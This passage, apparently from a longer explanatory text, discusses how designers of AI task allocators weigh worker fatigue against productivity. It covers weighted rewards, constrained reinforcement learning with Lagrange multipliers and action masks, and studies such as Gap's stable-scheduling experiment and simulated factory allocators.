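The right weight depends on the unit of the quantity it multiplies. If the office starts recording time in seconds instead of minutes, the designer has to divide the weight on time by 60 to keep the same trade-off. Suppose w is 0.1, far below the threshold, and a software update changes the fatigue score from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 100. If nobody adjusts w, a hard case adds 10 points instead of 0.10, the penalty grows from 0.01 to 1, and the worker gets no cases.

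Designers often try to avoid such problems by normalisation, which rescales the terms to a common range, as Su and colleagues do. This makes the weights easier to compare, but it hides the exchange rate in the choice of range. For example, the two daily results in the table above differ by 3 correct decisions and 1.2 units of fatigue. If the designer considers only these two terms, stretches each difference to a full point and gives both terms the same weight, avoiding one unit of fatigue is worth 3/1.2 = 2.5 correct decisions. Suppose the office then buys a better AI system, which gets 80% of hard cases right instead of 70%. The difference in correct decisions shrinks to 1.8, so after the ranges are recalculated, avoiding one unit of fatigue is worth only 1.5 correct decisions, even though the weights are still equal and nobody decided that the worker's fatigue should matter less.

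Fixed ranges avoid this drift. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for search agents, language models that look for information before answering. The reward is the quality of the answer plus 0.25 times the agent's progress in finding the right material. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, so progress can add at most 0.25, and a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. The weight of 0.25 was chosen after measuring, on 3,840 saved attempts, how often different weights would reverse the ranking of two attempts at the same question.

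That check would also be useful for allocators, since it shows the effect of a weight before training. A similar cap on a well-being term needs more thought, because if the term could subtract at most 0.25 points, no amount of strain could outweigh the difference between a correct and an incorrect decision.

### Time and exertion in a simulated gearbox factory

You, Ji and Wei (2026), in *Task Planning Under Uncertainties in Human–Robot Collaborative Assembly*, tested a weighted sum with and without its well-being terms. Their main experiment simulates the assembly of a two-stage planetary gearbox. It has 24 tasks, from incoming inspection to packaging, and some have to wait for others. The allocator decides which task comes next and whether a person, a robot or, for some tasks, both together will do it. The reward has four terms:

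reward = −(10 · ΔF + 1 · ΔU + 2 · ΔC + 2 · ΔV)

F is the people's expected total exertion, and U is its uncertainty. C is the expected makespan, the total time needed to finish the gearbox, and V is its uncertainty. The Δ before each letter means the change caused by the latest assignment. To calculate the uncertainties, You, Ji and Wei generate many artificial durations and exertion levels for each task, mark out three nested ranges of these values, and average the widths of the ranges.

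You, Ji and Wei used pilot runs to guide their choice of weights, aiming to make the exertion and time parts of the reward similar in size so that neither would dominate. This helps the learner, but counting one unit of exertion as much as five units of time needs a separate justification.

They then trained the allocator again with some of the weights set to zero, for one person and one robot:

| Terms in the reward | Makespan | Exertion |
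|---|---|---|
| Time only | 90.20 | 15.82 |
| Time and exertion | 92.14 | 12.14 |
| Exertion only | 125.38 | 11.63 |

Adding the exertion terms to a reward for time reduced exertion by 23.3% and lengthened the assembly by 2.2%. Then removing the time terms reduced exertion by only another 4.2% and lengthened the assembly by 36.1%. Most of the reduction in exertion therefore added little time. Each unit of exertion saved adds about 0.5 units of time between the first row and the second, and about 65 between the second and the third. The reward counts one unit of exertion as equal to five units of time, which is well between these figures. Weights half or twice as large would still have favoured the second row, so the exact choice mattered little here.

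The last row overstates how much extra time it takes to spare people. When You, Ji and Wei trained an allocator on the same assembly with a different learning algorithm, SAC, it reached the same exertion of 11.63 with a shorter makespan of 98.70. The exertion-only policy is therefore not on the Pareto front, the set of policies for which improving one objective means worsening another. It took longer than necessary because its reward did not include time. With the SAC result in its place, the last 4.2% reduction in exertion takes 7.1% more time.

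A well-being term in the reward also doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy for that reward. With two people and four robots, the proposed allocator had the shortest makespan of the eight methods tested (70.68) but also the highest exertion (7.76). An allocator trained with PPO, another standard learning algorithm, had a makespan of 71.20 and an exertion of 6.34, so the proposed method finished 0.7% sooner with 22% more exertion. Putting these results and their uncertainties into the reward formula gives −254 for the proposed method and −241 for PPO, so the proposed method scored worse under the weights it was trained on.

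The paper also shows why units matter. For 100 simulated runs of the same gearbox assembly, it gives an average makespan of 19.21 and an average exertion of 0.276, evidently on different scales from those in the table. On the table's scales, the exertion terms contribute about 125 points and the time terms about 228, which fits the aim of keeping the two similar in size. On the other scales, ten times the exertion would be 2.8 and twice the makespan would be 38.4, so time would have far more influence on the total than exertion.

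### The same method with four people

You, Ji and Wei also ran a laboratory experiment in which two men and two women, aged 25 to 32, each assembled a desktop computer with a robot. Each person did five trials with an allocator that accounted for uncertainty and five with one that did not. Both allocators penalized time and exertion, so the experiment can't show how people fare without a well-being term.

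| Participant | Time, with uncertainty terms | Time, without | Exertion, with uncertainty terms | Exertion, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109.60 | 95.33 | 0.202 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 103.36 | 88.14 | 0.170 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 77.86 | 102.05 | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 74.19 | 92.02 | 0.159 | 0.120 |

Adding uncertainty terms to the allocator reduced the standard deviation of the time, averaged over the participants, by 32.4%, and that of exertion by 26.5%. One reason was the change in who installed the power supply, which has to fit into a tight space and takes a variable amount of time to install. The allocator without uncertainty terms gave this task to the person, who was faster on average, while the allocator with them gave it to the robot.

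Under the uncertainty terms, participants 1 and 2 worked more slowly and with less exertion on average, while participants 3 and 4 worked faster and with more exertion, so nobody improved on both measures. Four people are too few to explain this pattern, but it shows that a group average can mislead. Exertion fell by 14% across the group even though it rose for half of the participants.

### Compromises that no weighting can find

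Maximizing a weighted sum can miss a good compromise whatever the weights. Suppose an allocator can choose among three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on output and well-being. All three are on the Pareto front, because switching from any of them to another lowers one of the two scores. If output has weight a and well-being has weight 1 − a, the policies' weighted sums are 10a, 10(1 − a) and 4. Either a or 1 − a is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5 and beats the compromise.

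On a graph, the straight line between the two extreme policies passes through (5, 5), and the compromise lies inside that line. A front that dents inward like this is called non-convex. A compromise scoring (6, 6) would have been outside the line and had the highest weighted score for any a between 0.4 and 0.6. Dents can appear when compromises are inefficient. For example, breaks too short for a person to recover still stop the production line. A designer who tried one weight after another would see the policy jump from one extreme to the other and might conclude that no compromise existed.

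The weighted sum has some merit even here, because an allocator that alternated daily between the two extreme policies would average (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both scores. This comparison is fair for output, since an employer can add up a month's output. But a worker whose well-being is 0 every other day may suffer an injury that the good days in between don't repair.

A different formula can select the compromise. If the reward is the smaller of the two scores, the three policies get 0, 0 and 4. This is still a single number, but it is harder to learn from. An allocator adds up rewards decision by decision, but the smaller of two daily totals isn't known until the day is over. The designer can keep the running totals in the state and give the whole reward at the end of the day, but then the learner has to work out which of the day's assignments contributed to it.

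The gearbox plans have no such dent. Each further unit of exertion saved adds more time than the last as we move from the fastest plan to the least tiring one, so a weighted sum can find the plan in the middle.

### Is one number enough?

The debate over combining goals into a single number extends well beyond task allocation. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities all serve the maximisation of reward. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. To maximise that reward, the robot would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things are, and encourage young children to make less mess. In their view, a single number can express a wide variety of goals, including "weighted combinations of objectives". They regard methods that keep several objectives apart as solutions to special cases.

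In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is a special case of a list of rewards. It is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single numbers, but not the reverse. They also pointed out that linear weights can't select policies in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that no single number can represent some orders of priority, such as putting safety first and using output only to break ties.

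A defender of single rewards can partly answer both points. A non-linear formula, such as taking the smaller of two scores, deals with dents. A single number can't represent strict priorities when the quantities vary continuously, but an allocator often has a limited set of choices, and then a large enough weight has the same effect. In the claims office, any w above 0.7 leads to the same assignments as a rule that puts the worker's fatigue before everything else.

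Other critics objected to the breadth of the claim. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless". McGill University's course slides, *Reward is Enough*, offer a more modest reading and suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title. They also raise the question of whether anyone can come up with the right reward. For an allocator, finding the right reward matters more than whether reward can produce intelligence. The kitchen robot might become very clever at keeping children away from the kitchen, which would count as a success under the hypothesis.

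Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who is one of those colleagues. Under Sutton's hypothesis, all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward, so it bears directly on whether a designer can write concern for workers into a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions goals have to meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, whether it holds depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

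According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a single reward cannot express goals that allow for incomparability or incommensurability. Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. A manager might consider a claims handler's exhaustion and a customer's wrongly refused claim incomparable or incommensurable. The allocator still has to assign the case, and any weighted sum will treat some amount of one as equivalent to some amount of the other.

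*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation. Suppose a manager wants each handler to do either fire claims or flood claims all day, and doesn't mind which. A reward based on one claim at a time can't make both an all-fire day and an all-flood day better than every mixed day, because a handler on a mixed day can always collect the better reward for each claim. Recording the previous claim's type in the state solves the problem. Well-being often depends on history too. For example, the fortieth investigation in a row can be duller than the first. The paper also gives algorithms that check whether a reward can express a given task and construct one if it can.

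The most useful argument for keeping the terms apart is that people are likely to get the trade-offs wrong at first and change their minds later, as Vamplew and colleagues expect. Suppose w is 0.5 in the claims office. An allocator that learns only the combined reward stores 0.70 for the worker and 0.68 for the AI system on a hard case. If the office then raises w to 1, the allocator can't update these numbers, because it didn't store how much of each came from fatigue. An allocator that stores correctness, minutes, pounds and fatigue separately can immediately recalculate the rewards as 0.65 for the worker and 0.68 for the AI system, and switch to the AI system. It can also report which term decided an assignment, which a handler might reasonably want to know. But when one assignment affects the next, it has to learn a separate policy in advance for each trade-off that people might choose.

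Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system learns a set of policies for different trade-offs, a policy that fits the current priorities is selected, and an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the choice. This lets people see what each trade-off would lead to before choosing one, but somebody still has to choose. A designer can also set limits on some harms, so that gains elsewhere can't justify exceeding them.

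### When better schedules also raise sales

A weight on well-being matters only where well-being and productivity conflict, and sometimes they don't. The best evidence comes from an experiment at the American clothing chain Gap, described in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018). Software at Gap drew up the shifts from sales forecasts and a budget of labour hours, so workers' hours changed from day to day and week to week, as is common in retail.

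The experiment ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Nineteen stores adopted a package of new practices and nine served as controls. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random, and the other three, where they had tested the package beforehand, stayed in the group that used it. Every store, including the controls, had already begun to publish schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts. The package added five practices:

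- an app for swapping shifts;
- standard start and end times;
- similar shifts for each person from week to week;
- a loose guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for a core team;
- extra staff at busy times, in the 13 stores that needed them.

The software stayed the same, and managers overrode its schedules by hand.

*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the later journal article on the experiment, estimates that productivity rose by 5.1%, with 3.3% more sales and 1.8% less labour. It compares stores by the group researchers assigned them to, whether or not managers carried out the practices. Williams and colleagues had earlier estimated that median sales rose by 7%. *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, a summary from Equitable Growth, one of the study's funders, also cites a 16.4% productivity gain from models that adjust for how closely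 stores followed the practices.

The effects on workers were more modest. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, found that self-rated sleep quality improved by 6% to 8%. The evidence on stress and physical symptoms was mixed, though stress fell by 15% among parents. There was no clear average effect on work-family conflict or food insecurity. These results come from surveys that 48% of eligible workers answered, with statistical corrections for nonresponse.

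Sales and sleep could improve together because the old schedules caused problems that the software didn't account for. Managers reported that people with regular shifts arrived on time more often, knew the stock better and needed less supervision. Drawing up the schedule also took less time. Changes in store traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours, so the irregular hours had less to do with customers than retailers tend to assume. Managers blamed much of the rest on late changes to deliveries and promotions, and on visits from head office.

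The stores were not on the Pareto front. An allocator whose reward counted lateness, lost sales and staff turnover might have found part of this improvement without any well-being term. But the experiment tested a package of practices that managers applied by hand in one company, so it can't show which practice caused the improvement or whether a learning system would have discovered it. It also made hours only modestly more stable, so it doesn't show how far a company could go before more stability began to cost it money.

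The interests of Gap and its workers did diverge over hours. In the spring of 2016, when the package had its strongest effect, hourly workers in stores using it averaged 18.3 hours a week, against 19.9 in the control stores. Equitable Growth attributes the saving in labour to punctuality rather than shorter schedules, but Williams and colleagues found that scheduled hours were also lower in the weeks when the package was in force. A reward that subtracts the cost of labour would count this reduction as a gain, even though about half of the part-time workers who answered the survey wanted more hours.

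## Setting limits on human strain instead of a price

If the reward only gives fatigue a weight, it allows any amount of strain that produces enough output. But if a doctor tells a claims handler to do at most 80 minutes of difficult cases a day, a large claim doesn't make the 90th minute acceptable. A designer can express such an instruction as a constraint, which the policy must satisfy even when breaking it would increase productivity.

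The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, but each action also has a cost. "Cost" here means any quantity the designer wants to limit, such as added fatigue, and not necessarily money. The aim is to:

- maximise the expected value of r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …
- keep the expected value of c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … at or below d

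Here c₀ is the cost of the present decision, c₁ is the cost of the next, and d is the limit. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that breaks any limit doesn't qualify, however high its return.

### The price of a ninth hard case

Suppose the claims office limits the worker's fatigue to 0.8 a day and drops the fatigue term from the reward. The reward for a hard case is then 0.75 if the worker takes it and 0.68 if the AI system does, and the AI system still gets all the routine cases. Each hard case adds 0.10 to the worker's fatigue, so the best policy within the limit gives the worker eight of the 12 hard cases.

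| Result of one day | No limit | Limit of 0.8 | No cases for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases for the worker | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Reward from the hard cases | 9.00 | 8.72 | 8.16 |
| Expected correct decisions, all cases | 30.6 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Worker's fatigue at the end | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

The limit singles out the middle column, which no fixed weight on added fatigue could do. It also implies a weight of 0.7 per unit of fatigue, because raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 would let the worker take a ninth case and add 0.07 to the reward. Under a weighted sum, all 12 cases switch to the AI system at this same weight.

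A weight sets the price of fatigue but lets the amount vary. With a weight of 1, halving the worker's pay raised the number of hard cases the worker got from zero to all 12. A limit fixes the amount of fatigue and lets the implied price vary. With a limit of 0.8, the worker gets eight hard cases both before and after the pay cut, while the implied price rises from 0.7 to 1.2.

### Raising the price until the limit holds

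An ordinary learner maximises a single reward and has no place for a separate limit. The usual workaround is to turn the limit into a price that changes during training. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ (lambda). In the claims office, the learner would maximise:

reward − λ · (fatigue − 0.8)

At any given moment this is a weighted sum, with λ as the weight on fatigue. After each round, the program compares fatigue with the limit and adjusts the price:

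new λ = λ + η · (fatigue − 0.8), or 0 if that is negative

The multiplier λ rises while fatigue is above the limit and falls while it is below. The step size η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose η is 0.5, λ starts at 0, and the allocator finds the best policy for the current λ before each day begins.

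| Day | λ | Hard cases for the worker | Fatigue | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 12 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 12 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 12 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 12 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 12 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |

From day 3 onwards the pattern repeats, with two days of 12 hard cases and then a day of none. Over each cycle the worker averages eight hard cases a day and a fatigue of 0.8, and the hard cases bring an average reward of 8.72, the same as under the best policy. But two days in three break the limit. Smaller steps would keep λ closer to 0.7, but the worker would still get all the hard cases or none each day.

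The office can't solve this by freezing λ and keeping the policy it has at that point. If it froze λ on day 4, the worker would get 12 hard cases every day from then on, and if it froze λ on day 5, the worker would get none. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that under certain conditions this kind of process meets its limits in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward, but only if λ keeps changing while the system is in use. They include λ in the state, so that the learner acquires a policy for every value of λ and can switch between them.

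They show that the difficulty also arises outside examples like the claims office. In their monitoring problem, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed weights on the three places can guarantee that the agent learns to do this.

Other remedies damp the swings. The basic rule reacts only to accumulated violations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds a term for the size of the present violation and another for how fast it is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns separate multipliers for different states and adds a penalty on the square of any violation.

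A squared penalty would work well in the claims office. Suppose we also subtract from the reward 10 times the square of any fatigue above 0.8. A ninth hard case then adds a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 and brings in only 0.07, so the worker gets eight cases even when λ is 0.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that enforcing a limit with a multiplier is easier than searching for a good fixed weight when the limit is a real requirement. They trained a classifier that had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. Smaller weights gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and larger ones gave 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target. The classifier was then right 84% of the time, compared with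 74% for the fixed weight that met the requirement most closely. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt takes a full training run.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) make a similar case for video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers who shape behaviour by adjusting the reward usually need several attempts, and the learner tends to exploit their mistakes. Stating the limits directly and letting multipliers set the weights removes some of this work.

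### A minimum as well as a maximum

Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, rewards the allocator only for accuracy but sets a minimum and a maximum share of images for the human expert. One multiplier rises when the expert's share exceeds the maximum, making each human assignment less attractive, and another rises when the share falls below the minimum, making human assignments more attractive. For example, to have the expert classify about 60% of the images, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65%.

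They compared FALCON with four methods that treat the expert's accuracy as constant. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the whole range from the expert classifying every image to the AI classifier handling them all.

| Images | FALCON | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.01 | 71.01 |
| Colon tissue | 84.13 | 83.24 |
| Photographs labelled by emotion | 64.40 | 63.26 |
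| Collagen fibres in mouse bone | 86.08 | 84.61 |

FALCON's lead was larger when the expert tired faster. When each method was tested on the same fatigue pattern it was trained on, FALCON led by 0.8 points with an expert who stayed accurate throughout, by 3.8 with normal fatigue and by 5.0 with rapid fatigue. Adding a memory of earlier cases to one of the competing methods improved its results when the AI classifier handled most of the images but worsened them when the expert did. FALCON outperformed both versions, so memory alone doesn't explain its lead.

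Zhang and colleagues also ran one test with a decline measured in radiologists, whose detection rate dropped from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in an earlier study of mammograms. FALCON again came first, but the test applied the mammogram decline to simulated answers about colon tissue.

These results show that an allocator can stay within a workload budget and still use it well, but accuracy is the only outcome measured, so they don't show that the budget protects anyone. The workload measure is also crude because every image counts as one unit, however difficult it is. Such an allocator is largely meant to send the hard images to the expert, so an expert at the upper limit of 65 images in 100 could get the 65 most tiring ones.

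A minimum can matter to workers too, although FALCON uses it only to control how the work is divided. Suppose the claims office buys an AI system that gets 80% of hard cases right. The reward for a hard case is then 0.78 if the AI system handles it and 0.75 if the worker does, so the worker gets no hard cases and the limit of 0.8 on fatigue has no effect. A minimum of four hard cases a day would keep the worker in practice and reduce the day's reward by 4 × 0.03 = 0.12, equivalent to £6.

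### Good days that cancel out bad ones

In the claims office, a cycle of two exhausting days and an idle one met the limit on average. Researchers call this error cancellation, because unnecessary caution in one round cancels out a violation in another. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a system can break its limit every other round and still have a total violation of zero by the usual measure. They compare this to crashing a vehicle into a wall and then driving too carefully the next time.

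Sengupta and colleagues ran into the problem with their allocator for Amazon's warehouses. They describe training as a game in which a "regulator" program sets one multiplier for each limit and a "learner" program finds a good policy for those multipliers. The regulator then checks which limits the policy broke, adjusts the multipliers and starts another round. The output is a mixture of the policies from all the rounds, and the theory guarantees only that this mixture approximately meets the limits.

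Their example has a safe region in the middle and dangerous regions to the left and right. A mixture that alternates between a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right averages out to the middle, but neither policy is ever safe. The same can happen to a worker when an office has two limits. Suppose the claims office requires at least four hard cases a day, to maintain skill, and at most eight, to prevent exhaustion. A cycle of 12, 12 and 0 averages eight, which satisfies both limits, but every day breaks one of them.

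The idle day does little to compensate the worker. Fatigue in the claims office returns to zero overnight, so by the third morning the worker has nothing left to recover from.

Sengupta and colleagues propose counting only violations, so that a policy well inside a limit earns no credit that could offset another policy's excess. In the 12, 12, 0 cycle, fatigue exceeds the limit of 0.8 by 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the average violation is 0.27, whereas it would be zero if offsetting were allowed. If the average violation is close to zero, most of the policies must be close to complying. Sengupta and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies found in training then scores within a certain margin of the best achievable. Müller and colleagues use the same kind of measure and prove that, with their multiplier method, the average violation per round shrinks towards zero, at least in problems with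 a limited number of states and actions.

Single policies that met all the limits appeared regularly in Amazon's simulation. The one Sengupta and colleagues report emptied 20.5 containers an hour, compared with 61.8 for a policy without limits and 9.2 for random choices. The policy without limits greatly overloaded the human stations and slightly broke a limit on the mix of containers sent for processing. The multipliers for two other limits, on large containers and on the robots' queues, stayed near zero because the policies hardly ever reached those limits. The human limit caps the number of containers waiting at the stations, so it prevents congestion but doesn't measure how tired the people there are.

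Counting only violations still leaves some bad days, because the workload under a single policy can vary by chance. Suppose the claims office settles on a policy that gives the worker each hard case with probability two thirds. Expected fatigue is exactly 0.8, so the policy satisfies the limit as a constrained decision process defines it. But the worker gets nine or more hard cases on 39% of days. FALCON's limits have the same weakness, since they apply to the expected workload.

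*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by including the remaining budget in the state. The worker would start each day with a budget of 0.8, and each hard case would use up 0.10. If the budget dropped below zero, the allocator would receive a large penalty at every step for the rest of the day. The allocator can then learn to assign hard cases more freely in the morning and more carefully in the afternoon. In theory the penalty is infinite, which rules out violations altogether, but in practice it is a large finite number, and the allocator may still exceed the budget while it is learning the consequences.

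### Removing forbidden assignments

An action mask avoids that period of trial and error by removing forbidden assignments before the allocator chooses. In the claims office, whenever a hard case arrives, the mask adds 0.10 to the worker's current fatigue and removes the worker from the options if the result is above 0.8. After eight hard cases, the AI system is the only option left. The mask has to leave at least one permitted action, so the allocator needs to be able to wait where every assignment would tire somebody.

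A mask needs a prediction of how much strain each assignment will add. This is easy in the claims office, where every hard case adds the same amount. The mask also works better if the allocator trains with it. Suppose the last four hard cases of each day are suspected frauds, which the AI system gets right only 50% of the time. The worker's advantage is 0.07 on an ordinary hard case and 0.27 on a fraud case. An allocator trained without the mask gives the worker every hard case, so when the mask is switched on, the worker reaches the limit after the first eight. This gains 8 × 0.07 = 0.56 over leaving everything to the AI system. An allocator trained with the mask can learn to reserve four of the eight cases for the frauds, which gains 4 × 0.07 + 4 × 0.27 = 1.36.

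Xue and colleagues train with the mask in their simulated duct factory. Their allocator estimates the return from each possible task. When it updates an estimate, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best task that the mask will permit next. The estimates therefore reflect how using up a worker's capacity now removes options later.

### Masks, multipliers and penalties in the duct factory

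The factory's layout and tasks come from a real plant. In each simulated run, one to three workers and one to three robots carry, load and weld parts until they finish an order. The reward favours progress and speed and has no term for fatigue.

Before each decision, the program checks every task each worker could do next. It calculates how long each step would take and how tired the worker would be at the end, using the particle filter's current estimates of how fast that worker tires and recovers. If predicted fatigue exceeds the limit of 0.95, the mask removes that task for that worker. A task stays available as long as at least one worker can do it within the limit. The allocator then chooses a task, and the nearest eligible worker or robot, or both, carries it out.

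Xue and colleagues compared this design with learners whose reward included a penalty for overwork, and with one that used a multiplier. In the table, makespan is an average in time steps, and overwork is the average number of times per run that a worker's fatigue exceeded the limit. D3QN is a learning algorithm that estimates the return from each action.

| Learner | Protection against fatigue | Makespan | Overwork |
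|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | Penalty | 1281.86 | 0.258 |
| PPO | Penalty | 1360.39 | 0.189 |
| PPO | Multiplier | 1329.02 | 0.267 |
| D3QN | Mask | 1300.24 | 0.011 |
| PPO | Mask | 1324.21 | 0.000 |
| PPO | Mask and multiplier | 1324.87 | 0.000 |

D3QN was the fastest method with a penalty. Replacing its penalty with a mask cut overwork by 96% and lengthened production by 1.4%, though the increase in time was not statistically significant (p = 0.219). The PPO rows give a cleaner test. Adding a mask to the version with a multiplier eliminated overwork and left the makespan practically unchanged.

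The multiplier did worse than the ordinary penalty at preventing overwork, even though it is meant to prevent violations. Xue and colleagues suggest that violations were too rare to give the learner a steady signal. This is evidence against one basic multiplier method in one factory, and the damped versions might have done better.

The results varied with staffing, which the averages don't show. With one worker, D3QN with a penalty broke the limit 0.75 times per run. The mask reduced that to zero and made production only 0.9% slower. With three workers, no method broke the limit. More than half of the overall difference in makespan between the two D3QN versions comes from runs with two workers and one robot. In those runs, the masked version was 8% slower and occasionally broke the limit, while the version with a penalty never did. That difference looks more like a result of uneven learning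 than of protecting people.

Adding a second worker also prevented most of the overwork, reducing D3QN's violations from 0.75 to 0.02 per run even without a mask, and it shortened production time. With only one worker, an allocator has no one else to give the work to, so it must either let that worker rest or break the limit.

The masks' near-perfect record is partly due to the simulation. The simulator calculates fatigue with the same equation that the particle filter assumes, so the filter only has to find the right parameters. If real fatigue followed a different equation, for example because it carried over from one day to the next, the filter could fit its parameters closely and still miss the build-up over a week. The fatigue readings in training were also almost free of noise. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a system can stay within a limit on its training data and still exceed it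 in use. A mask has the same risk because it relies on predictions.

Xue and colleagues also varied the limit after training, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The allocator with the D3QN mask finished its orders without violations when the limit was above 0.9. Below that, it sometimes exceeded the limit slightly, probably because its predictions leave out random delays, so a task that overruns tires the worker more than expected. The allocator with a multiplier did not adapt. Its makespan stayed the same at every limit, and its overwork was often close to one violation per run. The two differ because a mask checks each prediction against the current limit, while a learned policy reflects the limit used in training. With a mask, an employer could therefore lower the limit immediately for someone returning from illness, though the mask was not fully reliable in this test.

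### What a limit ignores

A limit gives no weight to harm below it. Suppose the worker in the claims office were better than the AI system by only 0.001 points per hard case. With a limit of 0.8 and no fatigue term, the allocator would still give the worker eight hard cases, using up the whole day's fatigue allowance for a gain of 0.008 points, worth 40 pence. A weight of just 0.1 on fatigue would prevent this.

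The duct factory shows the same pattern. In one run that Xue and colleagues describe in detail, the masked allocator and the one with a penalty tired the worker in much the same way until fatigue approached the limit of 0.95, when the masked allocator began to allow more rest. That limit is very high on a scale that ends at 1, and it doesn't correspond to any sudden increase in harm, because nothing in the fatigue equations changes there. Ramirez and colleagues accept this kind of objection. They say that where a quantity has no clear threshold, a limit may draw too sharp a line between acceptable and unacceptable, and a penalty may suit the problem better.

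The limit can also be too strict. Suppose the worker's fatigue has reached 0.8 when an unusual claim arrives that the AI system has only a 10% chance of getting right. Assigning the claim to the worker would bring 0.75, compared with 0.08 for the AI system, but the mask blocks this to avoid adding 0.10 of fatigue. An allocator can learn to keep some capacity in reserve, but only for events that were common enough in training. The office could let the worker volunteer for such a case, provided that refusing has no consequences.

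One answer to the objection is to use a weight and a limit together. With a weight of 0.3 and a limit of 0.8, the worker still gets eight ordinary hard cases, because each yields 0.72 after the penalty, compared with 0.68 from the AI system. Cases on which the worker's advantage is below 0.03 go to the AI system. The designer still has to choose a weight, but setting it too low does less damage because of the limit. Even with a weight of zero, the worker would end the day with strain at 0.8 instead of 1.20.

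Limits also have an advantage that doesn't depend on how well they describe harm. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a stated limit can be checked and contested, and that everyone can see when somebody relaxes it. Lowering a weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. This argument is convincing for workers, who could compare their own fatigue record with a limit of 0.8 but could do little with knowing that w is 0.35. But it holds only if the fatigue measure stays fixed. If the office decided that a hard case adds 0.08 to fatigue instead of 0.10, the worker would get ten hard cases a day under the same limit of 0.8.

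## Who decides how much well-being is worth

Someone has to choose the numbers for both weights and limits, and engineers often do so for reasons that have little to do with how much well-being matters.

### Weights that balance the arithmetic

In the gearbox factory, You, Ji and Wei weighted exertion by 10 and time by 2 to make the two terms similar in size. A unit of exertion therefore counted as much as five units of time. With those weights, the exertion their allocator saved would have justified making the assembly up to a fifth slower. Choosing the weights this way didn't require anyone to decide whether sparing the workers that much exertion was worth such a delay.

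Matching sizes can also shift the weight on strain in the wrong direction, so that strain counts for less where people suffer more of it. Suppose a second factory has the same makespan but twice the exertion. A designer who matches sizes there would halve the weight on exertion to 5, and each unit of exertion would be worth only 2.5 units of time.

Another common method is trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For eight of them, the researchers explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the car drove well enough. The only value judgement in this method is made by the person watching, and an engineer watching a simulated factory will notice a late order more easily than a worker's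 sore shoulder.

### What people choose when they play the manager

In 1973 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether organisations should deliberately sacrifice some efficiency to make work more enjoyable. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured how much people would sacrifice. They asked 200 Americans to imagine being a manager who assigns "special projects" to either an employee or an AI system. For each project, participants saw two numbers:

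- the employee's expected accuracy minus the AI system's, from −35 to +35 points;
- how much more or less the employee would enjoy the project than their usual work, from −100 to +100 points.

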